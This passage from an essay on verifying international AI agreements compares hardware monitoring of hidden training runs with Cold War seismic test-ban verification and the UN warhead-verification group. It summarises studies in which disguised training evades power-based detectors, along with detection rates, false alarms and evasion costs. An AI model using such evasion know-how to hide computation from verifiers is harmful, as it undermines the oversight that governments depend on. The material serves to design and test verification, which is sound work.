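The proposal is also more advanced for inference than for training. One set of taps can monitor a few hundred chips doing inference. To monitor training, the verifier would have to put the taps around a whole cluster or inside its much faster internal network. Under the declaration rule, the design could therefore help show that an inference centre was doing only inference, but it is less ready to confirm the size of a declared training run. Cankaya himself doubts that checking totals such as training compute would be enough to stop secret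 development.

### What researchers have measured

In four studies from 2026, researchers tested whether physical signals can show that chips are training a model. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to recognise patterns in them.

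An operator who controls a chip's software might falsify its built-in readings, so two other studies measured the current from outside the chip, using a coil around the power cables. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on an Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks that did not involve AI. They found that training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits this step and the chip draws less power.

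Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 but gave his detection program only the recordings of permitted work (idling and inference). The program then flagged anything that looked different, so the method does not require predicting how an operator might disguise training.

The fourth study, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. The study's detection program follows this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts.

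| Study | Hardware | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy across all work | 43 to 87% for the hardest types |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | one H200 | 97% accuracy across all work | at least 99% for three types, 48 to 88% for the fourth |
| Kimpson | one H200 | at least 99.9% of five-second windows | all 188 episodes hidden among inference |
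| Kimpson and colleagues | none (simulation) | at least 96%, with 1% false alarms | at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

The results for ordinary training are impressive, but verifying a treaty also requires detecting training that operators hide. In both studies where the program learned from examples of training, it performed much worse against at least one disguise that was not in those examples. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the drop in power during weight updates. They designed the rule after seeing how that disguise worked, so the result is little evidence of how well their program would detect a new one.

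Kimpson's method did better on disguises that were new to it, but he did not test it against an operator who adapts to the detector. It also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, and the verifier will notice. But if the operator gets training into the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

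Disguising training makes it slower or requires more compute. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it cut training speed by 28 to 69%, which would stretch a 29-day run on 100,000 chips to between 40 and 94 days. Kimpson and colleagues found that, in small training experiments, the best way to evade their simulated meter required 93 to 267% more compute. A company might not accept the extra time and compute, but a government that badly wanted a secret model probably would. The delay would still give a verifier more time to notice.

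False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed training. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work. If a verifier used it once on each of 10,000 chips doing permitted work, it would flag about 300 of them. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips behaved the same way, they would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

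Cankaya points out that a failed check could be the result of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. A verifier could reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many chips over a longer period, since a run of 10^26 operations would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. But the two sides would still have to agree on what to do about an alarm nobody could explain. Test-ban negotiators had the same difficulty with unidentified earthquakes.

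The methods differ in how much they slow the computation and how much they disclose. Taking Rahman and Tajdari's readings did not measurably slow the chips, and the readings contain no weights, code or training data. An earlier method that used Nvidia's profiling software made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. A fast external probe picks up more detail, but that detail could expose secrets, since other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of a model. A developer might reasonably suspect that an inspector's probe was there to steal them.

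None of these experiments measured how large a training run was. Recognising training is similar to what seismologists call identification, but the declaration rule has a threshold, as the 1974 treaty did, and smaller runs would be legal. The verifier therefore also needs to estimate a run's size, much as seismologists estimate an explosion's yield. To do this, the verifier would have to add up training time over all the chips involved and know how fast they were working. If the chips were in different data centres, the verifier would also have to work out which of them were training the same model.

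The evidence also comes from a narrow range of equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp used an H200 hosted by the engineering firm Amodo Design, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million weights. Results from one type of chip may not hold elsewhere, just as those from Nevada did not in 1959. Rahman and Tajdari did test their programs on different types of chip. A program trained on one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but programs trained on consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-centre ones. They tested at most eight chips at a time, all made by Nvidia.

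None of these studies measured a real data centre with thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their traces come from a model. They chose the strength of the inference signal, although they tried to make it hard to distinguish from training. Their meter would also respond to any other work with a similar rhythm.

### No joint test and no working prototype

None of these studies reports a test run jointly by rival governments or rival companies. In the experiments, the same researchers designed both the disguises and the programs meant to detect them. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of this, which is more demanding than a single test, and published their code so that others can try to defeat it. Their work is still very different from a test in which an operator with its own engineers and secrets tries to deceive a verifier it distrusts.

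| Kind of evidence | Seismic programme | AI verification, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment | Geneva conference, 1958 | several reports, by overlapping groups |
| Paper design | GSE reports, 1978 and 1979 | several, without full working instructions |
| Component experiment | arrays and test explosions, from the late 1950s | sensors on up to eight chips, and simulations |
| Joint test between rivals | 1984 data exchange, 1988 explosions | none reported |
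| Working prototype | GSETT-3, from 1995 | none reported |

AI researchers are moving through the early stages faster than the seismologists did. The current H200 measurements came little more than a year after the UN brief, whereas the GSE took eight years to reach its first full test. But the GSE started with existing stations and far more national research. Cankaya's paper is closer to the GSE's 1978 outline than to its 1979 working instructions, because it still leaves open how much traffic each hash should cover and where the verifier's own equipment should be.

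AI researchers have also designed whole verification systems before doing most of the experiments on the components, the reverse of the order in seismology. They have barely measured how well those components perform. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for pilot programmes and for outsiders to attack the proposed systems. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

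*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, offers a crude alternative for governments that do not want to wait. It would require operators to switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This would work with present technology, at least for chips whose location the inspectors knew. It would also shut down any legitimate services running on those chips, so Scher and Thiergart would reserve it for emergencies and periods of transition.

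## The case for and against a similar expert group for AI

The argument for giving AI its own version of the GSE is an argument from analogy. It depends on three claims:

- Verification methods take years to develop, so researchers have to start before diplomats do.
- Rival governments can test the methods together before they agree on any limits.
- If both sides helped to produce the results, they will have less to argue about later.

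Daley makes a cautious version of this argument in his August 2026 essay. He treats the GSE as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but calls it "an imperfect model" because the group took two decades and worked within an established system of arms control. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Each government could keep developing AI without being surprised by the other's largest runs.

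One successful case is weak support for a general claim. If the 1994 negotiations had failed, few people would now cite the GSE as a model, even though its work would have been just as good. Joint research also cannot make governments want an agreement. Daley points out that a government that was behind in AI would welcome warning of its rival's plans, but one that expected a large lead to become permanent would have little reason to give such warning. The GSE never faced this problem so acutely. By 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two treaties limiting nuclear tests, and neither expected one more underground explosion to decide their rivalry.

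### Does the work have to take twenty years?

The GSE spent very little of its time on experiments. Its data-exchange tests of 1984 and 1991 lasted less than four months in total and were more than six years apart. The experts spent much of the remaining time on national research and on drafting reports that everyone could accept. Meanwhile, communications improved and governments became more willing to share data.

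AI experiments can be much quicker than seismic ones. The 930 recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp made of one AI chip total less than 80 minutes. Researchers can also rent the chips, whereas a seismologist who needed better coverage of the southern oceans had to find an island and build a station there.

An AI group's results may not stay useful for long. If the group started in January 2027 and kept to the GSE's timetable, it would run its first full test in 2035, and negotiations would not open until 2044. Chip makers bring out a new generation every year or two, and a program that recognises training on one type of chip may fail on another.

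Daley therefore proposes short test cycles that researchers can revise as they go. The cycles could begin with unofficial exercises or with parallel national ones, in which each country runs its own tests. This answers the objection for the experiments, but it does less to speed up agreement between governments, which took the GSE longer than its measurements did. The experts needed four drafts in one week of 1977 just to settle a chapter on data centres.

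The history also only partly supports the claim that verification takes years to develop. Marshall's experts designed the treaty's three newer networks in about two years, using the seismic system as a model. Building the stations took much longer, which is a reason to start early on AI verification equipment that would have to be mass-produced.

Verification of an AI agreement would also have to work faster in operation. The prototype seismic centre normally published its reviewed bulletin within two days, which was soon enough because governments could still respond after a test. Daley argues that monitors who discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model provide information but no warning. If a run at the 10^26 threshold took 29 days, and an inspection were delayed by three weeks, as could have happened under China's test-ban proposals, eight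 days would remain to intervene. Joint tests would have to measure how long a method takes to produce a justified alarm, and governments would need to rehearse their response.

### Earthquakes and training runs

Seismologists could use earthquakes, which nobody owns, as test signals. A Soviet station could send its readings of an earthquake in Chile to Stockholm without revealing anything about Soviet weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union was so cautious that it nominated only one station for the group's 1984 test, far from its nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

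Companies and governments that do large training runs want to keep the details secret. But researchers can make their own signals by training an openly available model on public data in a rented data centre. In one way this is better than using earthquakes, because the researchers know when the run started, how many chips it used and whether they disguised it. To estimate what the 1991 network had missed, NORSAR's seismologists had to compare its bulletins with other lists of seismic events, which were also incomplete.

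A staged test could also include cheating, which the GSE's trials never did. In an AI test, one team could try to conceal a run while another tried to find it. If the teams came from rival countries, it would be hard for either to accuse the other of being lenient with its own equipment.

Scale is the main limit on staged tests. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, renting a thousand for a week would cost about $500,000. They would perform 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a four-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the declaration rule. Staging a run at that threshold would cost about $210 million. A government could pay that, but it would be far cheaper to attach the monitoring equipment to a large run a company was already doing, although the equipment would then record real commercial secrets.

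A government that joined the GSE could usually offer data its seismologists already collected, but an official appointed to an AI group could not so easily offer a private company's data centre. Daley wants AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, government agencies and independent scientists to take part in the testing, and warns that each has different secrets and incentives. For example, a company might favour a method that would cost its competitors more.

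Governments could deal with some of this by requiring access for tests in procurement contracts or licences. Companies and scientists could also start without an official group, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did in 1986. But a private test between American and Chinese laboratories would need both governments' approval, as the Council's project needed the Soviet leadership's.

### When monitoring reveals too much

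Daley takes his most serious objection from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain why arms control is so rare. In his summary, a government needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem is worst when the government cannot learn enough from outside and has to enter places where permitted and prohibited work go on side by side.

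Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compared missiles with biological weapons to show how much the technology matters. Missile silos are large, fixed and look unlike civilian buildings, so another country can count them from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and military programmes. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers would also help a rival estimate how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

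Seismic monitoring mostly avoided this conflict because a station thousands of kilometres away records the explosion but reveals little about the device. The conflict arose once there were instruments closer to the tests. In 1987 the Soviet military shut down the American stations in Kazakhstan for each nuclear test, which protected its secrets but removed the most useful signals. AI verification would usually face the conflict from the start, since the methods that measure chip use need equipment or records from inside the data centre.

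Better analysis will not necessarily help, because software that is good at finding forbidden training may also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule from data that seemed harmless. The inspected country has to consider what its rival might learn from the stored data both now and in ten years. Daley expects a cycle in which the inspected country restricts data for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and the doubts lead to demands for more access.

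Suppose, for example, that a verifier needs at least 6 units of access to be confident, and the other side will allow at most 5. New software reduces the verifier's need to 4, which should make an agreement possible. But if the software also lets the verifier learn more secrets from each unit, the other side may lower its limit to 3, leaving the verifier still one unit short.

Daley shows that this cycle is plausible, but he gives no example of better monitoring that made an agreement harder to reach. The history of seismic verification contains examples of the opposite. Analysis of Lg waves recorded in Norway made estimates of Soviet yields more accurate without requiring anyone to go nearer to the test site. The effect of better monitoring on reaching an agreement depends on whether it lets a verifier monitor from further away or only extract more from the same data.

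As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Some designs for AI verification attempt this with hashes or a neutral data centre. Daley also cites work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he says it is still conjecture that such methods would hold up against a hostile state.

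The risk of leakage is also an argument for joint testing, because testing how well a system catches cheating does not show how much it reveals. In one possible test, one side would run a data centre for a month and give the other only the information the monitoring equipment was supposed to disclose. The other side's analysts would then try to work out secrets such as the model's size or the schedule of experiments. Using a dummy model would make this fairly safe for both sides.

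An AI group's results would be harder to publish than the GSE's. Outsiders could check the GSE's bulletins against their own earthquake lists, as NORSAR did, but a detailed account of how a team hid an AI training run could help someone else hide one. Daley suggests giving sensitive tests to a panel with security clearance, or one that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. That may be unavoidable, but everyone outside the panel would have to accept its conclusions without being able to check them, and the countries outside it would gain least.

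### A moving target

The physics of an underground explosion has not changed since 1957, so old recordings are still useful. Governments disagreed for decades about the terms of a test ban, but any version would have required detecting explosions. By contrast, AI researchers do not yet know which rule they would be verifying. A limit on the size of training runs, a ban on particular capabilities and an order to switch chips off would each need different evidence.

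Even a rule about training compute could stop being useful. Daley thinks training compute is sensible to monitor in the near future, because a very large run needs many chips and a lot of power and coordination. But developers can sometimes make a model more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers, with no new training run to declare.

Better algorithms would also make the threshold less effective over time. If they halved the computation needed for a given model every year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 4 × 10^23 after eight years, the time the GSE took to reach its first full test. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in less than two weeks.

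Experts could respond by testing methods that would be useful under many rules. Counting chips, checking random samples of an operator's records and protecting sensors from tampering do not depend on a particular threshold. An AI agreement could also put its threshold in an operational manual, as the test-ban treaty did with its technical requirements.

This answer works well for known data centres but poorly for hidden ones. Inspectors already cannot rule out secret facilities with many more than a thousand chips, so they could not come close to verifying a threshold that a thousand chips could reach. Joint tests could show when inspectors could no longer verify the rule, which would be useful to know even though the tests could not make it verifiable again.

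### Would shared results settle disputes?

The best evidence that they would is that the dispute over Soviet yields faded after American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988.

New data can also make a dispute worse, as American measurements of underground explosions did in January 1959. The Soviet delegates had taken no part in the measurements and at first refused to discuss them. The 1988 experiment went better partly because both sides took part and had agreed beforehand what to measure. By then the Soviet government also wanted the dispute to end, so the method does not fully explain the better result.

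How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice that could not be settled by either set of measurements. For a rule on training runs, governments would have to choose the smallest undeclared run that the system must detect, and how reliably and quickly it must do so. They would also have to decide how to count a run that a developer splits among several companies or countries. Opponents could use any of these questions as a reason to reject the agreement, as opponents of a test ban did with decoupling.

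To make this harder, Daley wants the parties to agree before each test which kinds of cheating it will cover. He also asks for independent replication, confidence intervals and disclosure of funding. Opponents could still raise a new way to cheat after the test, sometimes with good reason, but they would have to explain why it mattered, and the experts could add it to the next round.

An AI group could also adopt the rule that barred the GSE from judging whether its network was adequate. It might report that a method detected 90% of disguised runs within ten days and raised two false alarms a year, and leave governments to decide whether that was enough. This would keep political argument out of the technical work as far as possible, but governments could still ask for calculations that suited them, as the Soviet delegation did in 1977.

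### Copying the GSE for nuclear warheads

Supporters of nuclear disarmament have already tried to copy the GSE. They want to work out how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled its nuclear warheads without learning how the warheads were built. This problem is more like AI verification than seismic monitoring is, because in both cases the object being inspected is secret.

In May 2017 the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a London charity, set out the idea in *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification*. VERTIC had held workshops in Vienna and Pretoria for 33 researchers, diplomats and officials from 11 countries. The participants thought the GSE had shown the value of technical preparation before negotiations, and that a similar group could do joint research while political obstacles prevented a treaty. VERTIC expected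 the group could start work in the early 2020s.

VERTIC gave an idealised account of the precedent. It described the GSE as the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, although the forum it belonged to was negotiating a chemical weapons ban in the 1980s. It also described the group's research as unconnected to political negotiations, although Soviet test-ban policy helped bring about the change to waveform exchange in 1986. But VERTIC recognised that warheads would be a much broader subject than seismology. The experts would have to deal with many kinds of material, equipment and facility, some highly sensitive, without assuming which steps towards disarmament governments would take.

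After two more workshops, VERTIC repeated the case for a group in *Verification Matters No 13* (November 2017). Meanwhile, the United Nations was preparing a study by government-appointed experts, which the General Assembly had requested in December 2016 by 175 votes to none. Those experts agreed on a report in April 2019, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA)'s announcement, *Group of Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification* (2019).

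The General Assembly then asked for a second study, which was to cover the idea of a scientific and technical group. According to UNODA, the study had up to 25 participants and four one-week sessions in 2021 and 2022. The participants adopted their report in May 2023. The summary in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* shows that they discussed the proposed group, but they did not agree that it should be set up.

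In its later comments to the UN, the Russian Federation stressed a more basic disagreement. The experts had never reached consensus on whether it made sense to develop verification methods in advance for possible disarmament negotiations. The first claim in the case for an AI group is that such advance work makes sense, and government experts could not agree on this even for nuclear weapons after two rounds of study.

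Brazil and Norway took up the proposal in 2024. Norway's foreign ministry had already helped pay for VERTIC's 2017 research. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* reports that the two countries' representatives told an audience in Vienna that verification work was neither a substitute for disarmament nor a condition for it. On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 1, with one abstention, for the resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), which did not create the group but asked the Secretary-General to find out what governments thought of creating one.

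The consultation included three informal meetings in Geneva and New York in the first half of 2025. Several participants suggested the GSE as a model, according to the July 2025 issue of VERTIC's newsletter *Trust & Verify*. Most of them recognised that verification depends on each treaty's terms, so they did not want the group to write a standard procedure, but they thought that studying the options systematically would help future negotiators.

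The newsletter also repeats the explanation given by Ola Dahlman, the GSE's former chairman, and his co-authors, who credited the group's success to the commitment of scientists and institutions in many countries, its long mandate and its leadership. These conditions helped, but the list leaves out the advantage of studying earthquakes, which were never secret.

UN members voted to establish the group in late 2025, by 170 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) reprints the decision. The group differs considerably from the GSE.

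| | GSE | UN group on warhead verification |
|---|---|---|
| From first proposal to decision | three months | more than eight years |
| Members | experts appointed by governments | 21 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| First four sessions | in about a year | between January 2027 and September 2029 |
| Subject | detecting and identifying seismic events | eight areas, from declarations to missiles |
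| Experiments | allowed from the start where feasible | not among the listed objectives |

The comparison in the first row is a little unfair, because Sweden officially proposed the GSE, while VERTIC is a charity. The decision came about a year and a half after Brazil and Norway's initiative, which is still several times as long as it took in 1976.

Governments explained their reservations in November 2025, according to an unofficial machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The United States voted against the group because of its cost. Iran abstained, complaining that the membership criteria were too restrictive and unclear. India voted in favour but wanted government experts who worked by consensus under the Conference on Disarmament. Egypt also voted in favour but warned that nuclear powers could use the subject as another excuse to delay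 disarmament.

India had a point about government experts. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity can speak more freely, but they cannot promise their countries' equipment or data. The GSE could run worldwide tests because the governments that sent the experts also supplied the stations. But India's demand for consensus would have been a step backwards from the GSE, whose mandate allowed members to record dissenting views, as the new group's does.

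Egypt's warning also applies to AI. A government that did not want limits on AI could join an expert group and then argue that any agreement should wait for the group's results. The GSE did not prevent a treaty in this way, but it met for years while the American government continued testing and did not intend to negotiate a complete ban. Such a delay would matter more for a technology that changes quickly.

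The slow progress on warheads also weakens the argument that the GSE succeeded because it could rely on existing institutions. Those institutions did help. The disarmament bodies helped Sweden get a group approved in a few months, and the World Meteorological Organization let the experts use its communications network. But the supporters of the warhead group also had the Conference on Disarmament and the UN, as well as a successful precedent to point to, and they still needed years. Existing institutions are evidently not enough when the subject is secret and the most important governments are not interested.

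Joint research on secret objects is possible. VERTIC lists several projects outside the UN, including a British-Norwegian study of how to verify that warheads have been dismantled. That project needed the consent of two governments instead of nearly 200. Interest in the subject has also continued. *Exploring verification pathways* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announces that an expert panel will present six new papers in Geneva on 10 December 2026, a few weeks before the UN group's sessions are due to begin. They are policy papers, which fall far short of shared experiments.

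### How existing AI bodies compare

The GSE was useful for verification because governments appointed its members, its mandate lasted for many years, rival powers took part, and the participants tested equipment and procedures together. Each of the main international AI bodies has some of these features.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says they will serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and produce annual reports on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They serve independently of governments and companies, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*, and their first report was due before a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026.

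The panel shows that the UN can act quickly on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025, and its members were in place by the following February. But writing an assessment requires very little of governments. They did not have to open their data centres to inspectors or reveal how they use AI, and they probably would not have agreed so quickly if they had.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is another review of published research. About 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated people to the advisory panel for its first full edition, published in January 2025. The report can give rival governments a common account of the evidence, much as the SIPRI study did for seismology in the late 1960s, but its contributors do not run experiments together.

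Several countries and the European Union formed a network of government AI institutes in November 2024, and some of its members have since tested the same AI models and compared their methods. These joint exercises are the nearest existing practice to the GSE's data-exchange tests, since the institutes can find out whether different teams following the same instructions get the same answer. But China was not a founding member, and the institutes have been testing how models behave, which is a different problem from checking whether an operator has hidden a training run.

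In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a separate dialogue on "super intelligence", and the American government also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments would be the most important parties to any agreement on large training runs, but the announcement concerned talks between officials and included no programme of tests.

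| Body | Appointed by governments? | Standing mandate? | Rivals take part? | Shared tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | yes | yes, 1976 to 1996 | yes | yes, of a verification system |
| UN scientific panel | by the General Assembly, in a personal capacity | three-year terms | as individuals, not for their governments | no, assessments only |
| International AI Safety Report | advisory panel only | successive editions | yes, as advisers on the first full edition | no, a review of research |
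| Network of AI institutes | yes | yes | China not a founding member | yes, of AI models |
| US–China dialogue | yes | further exchange planned | yes | none announced |

Between them, the dialogue and the network of institutes have the features that matter most for joint testing, but neither has them all. The simplest way to combine them would be for the United States and China to add a small technical group to their dialogue and give it the kind of task the institutes already carry out. Each side could stage training runs on its own chips, disguise some of them, and send the sensor recordings to the other side to identify. Neither side would need to admit foreign inspectors or use a commercially valuable model.

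Such a test would resemble the bilateral experiment of 1988 more than the GSE. It could start sooner than a group that needed the approval of the whole UN, but other countries would have to trust two powers that might both prefer not to share the results. Daley acknowledges that his two-country example is simplified, and that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states with relevant chips, cloud services or training capacity. Those states would have good reason to ask for the recordings.
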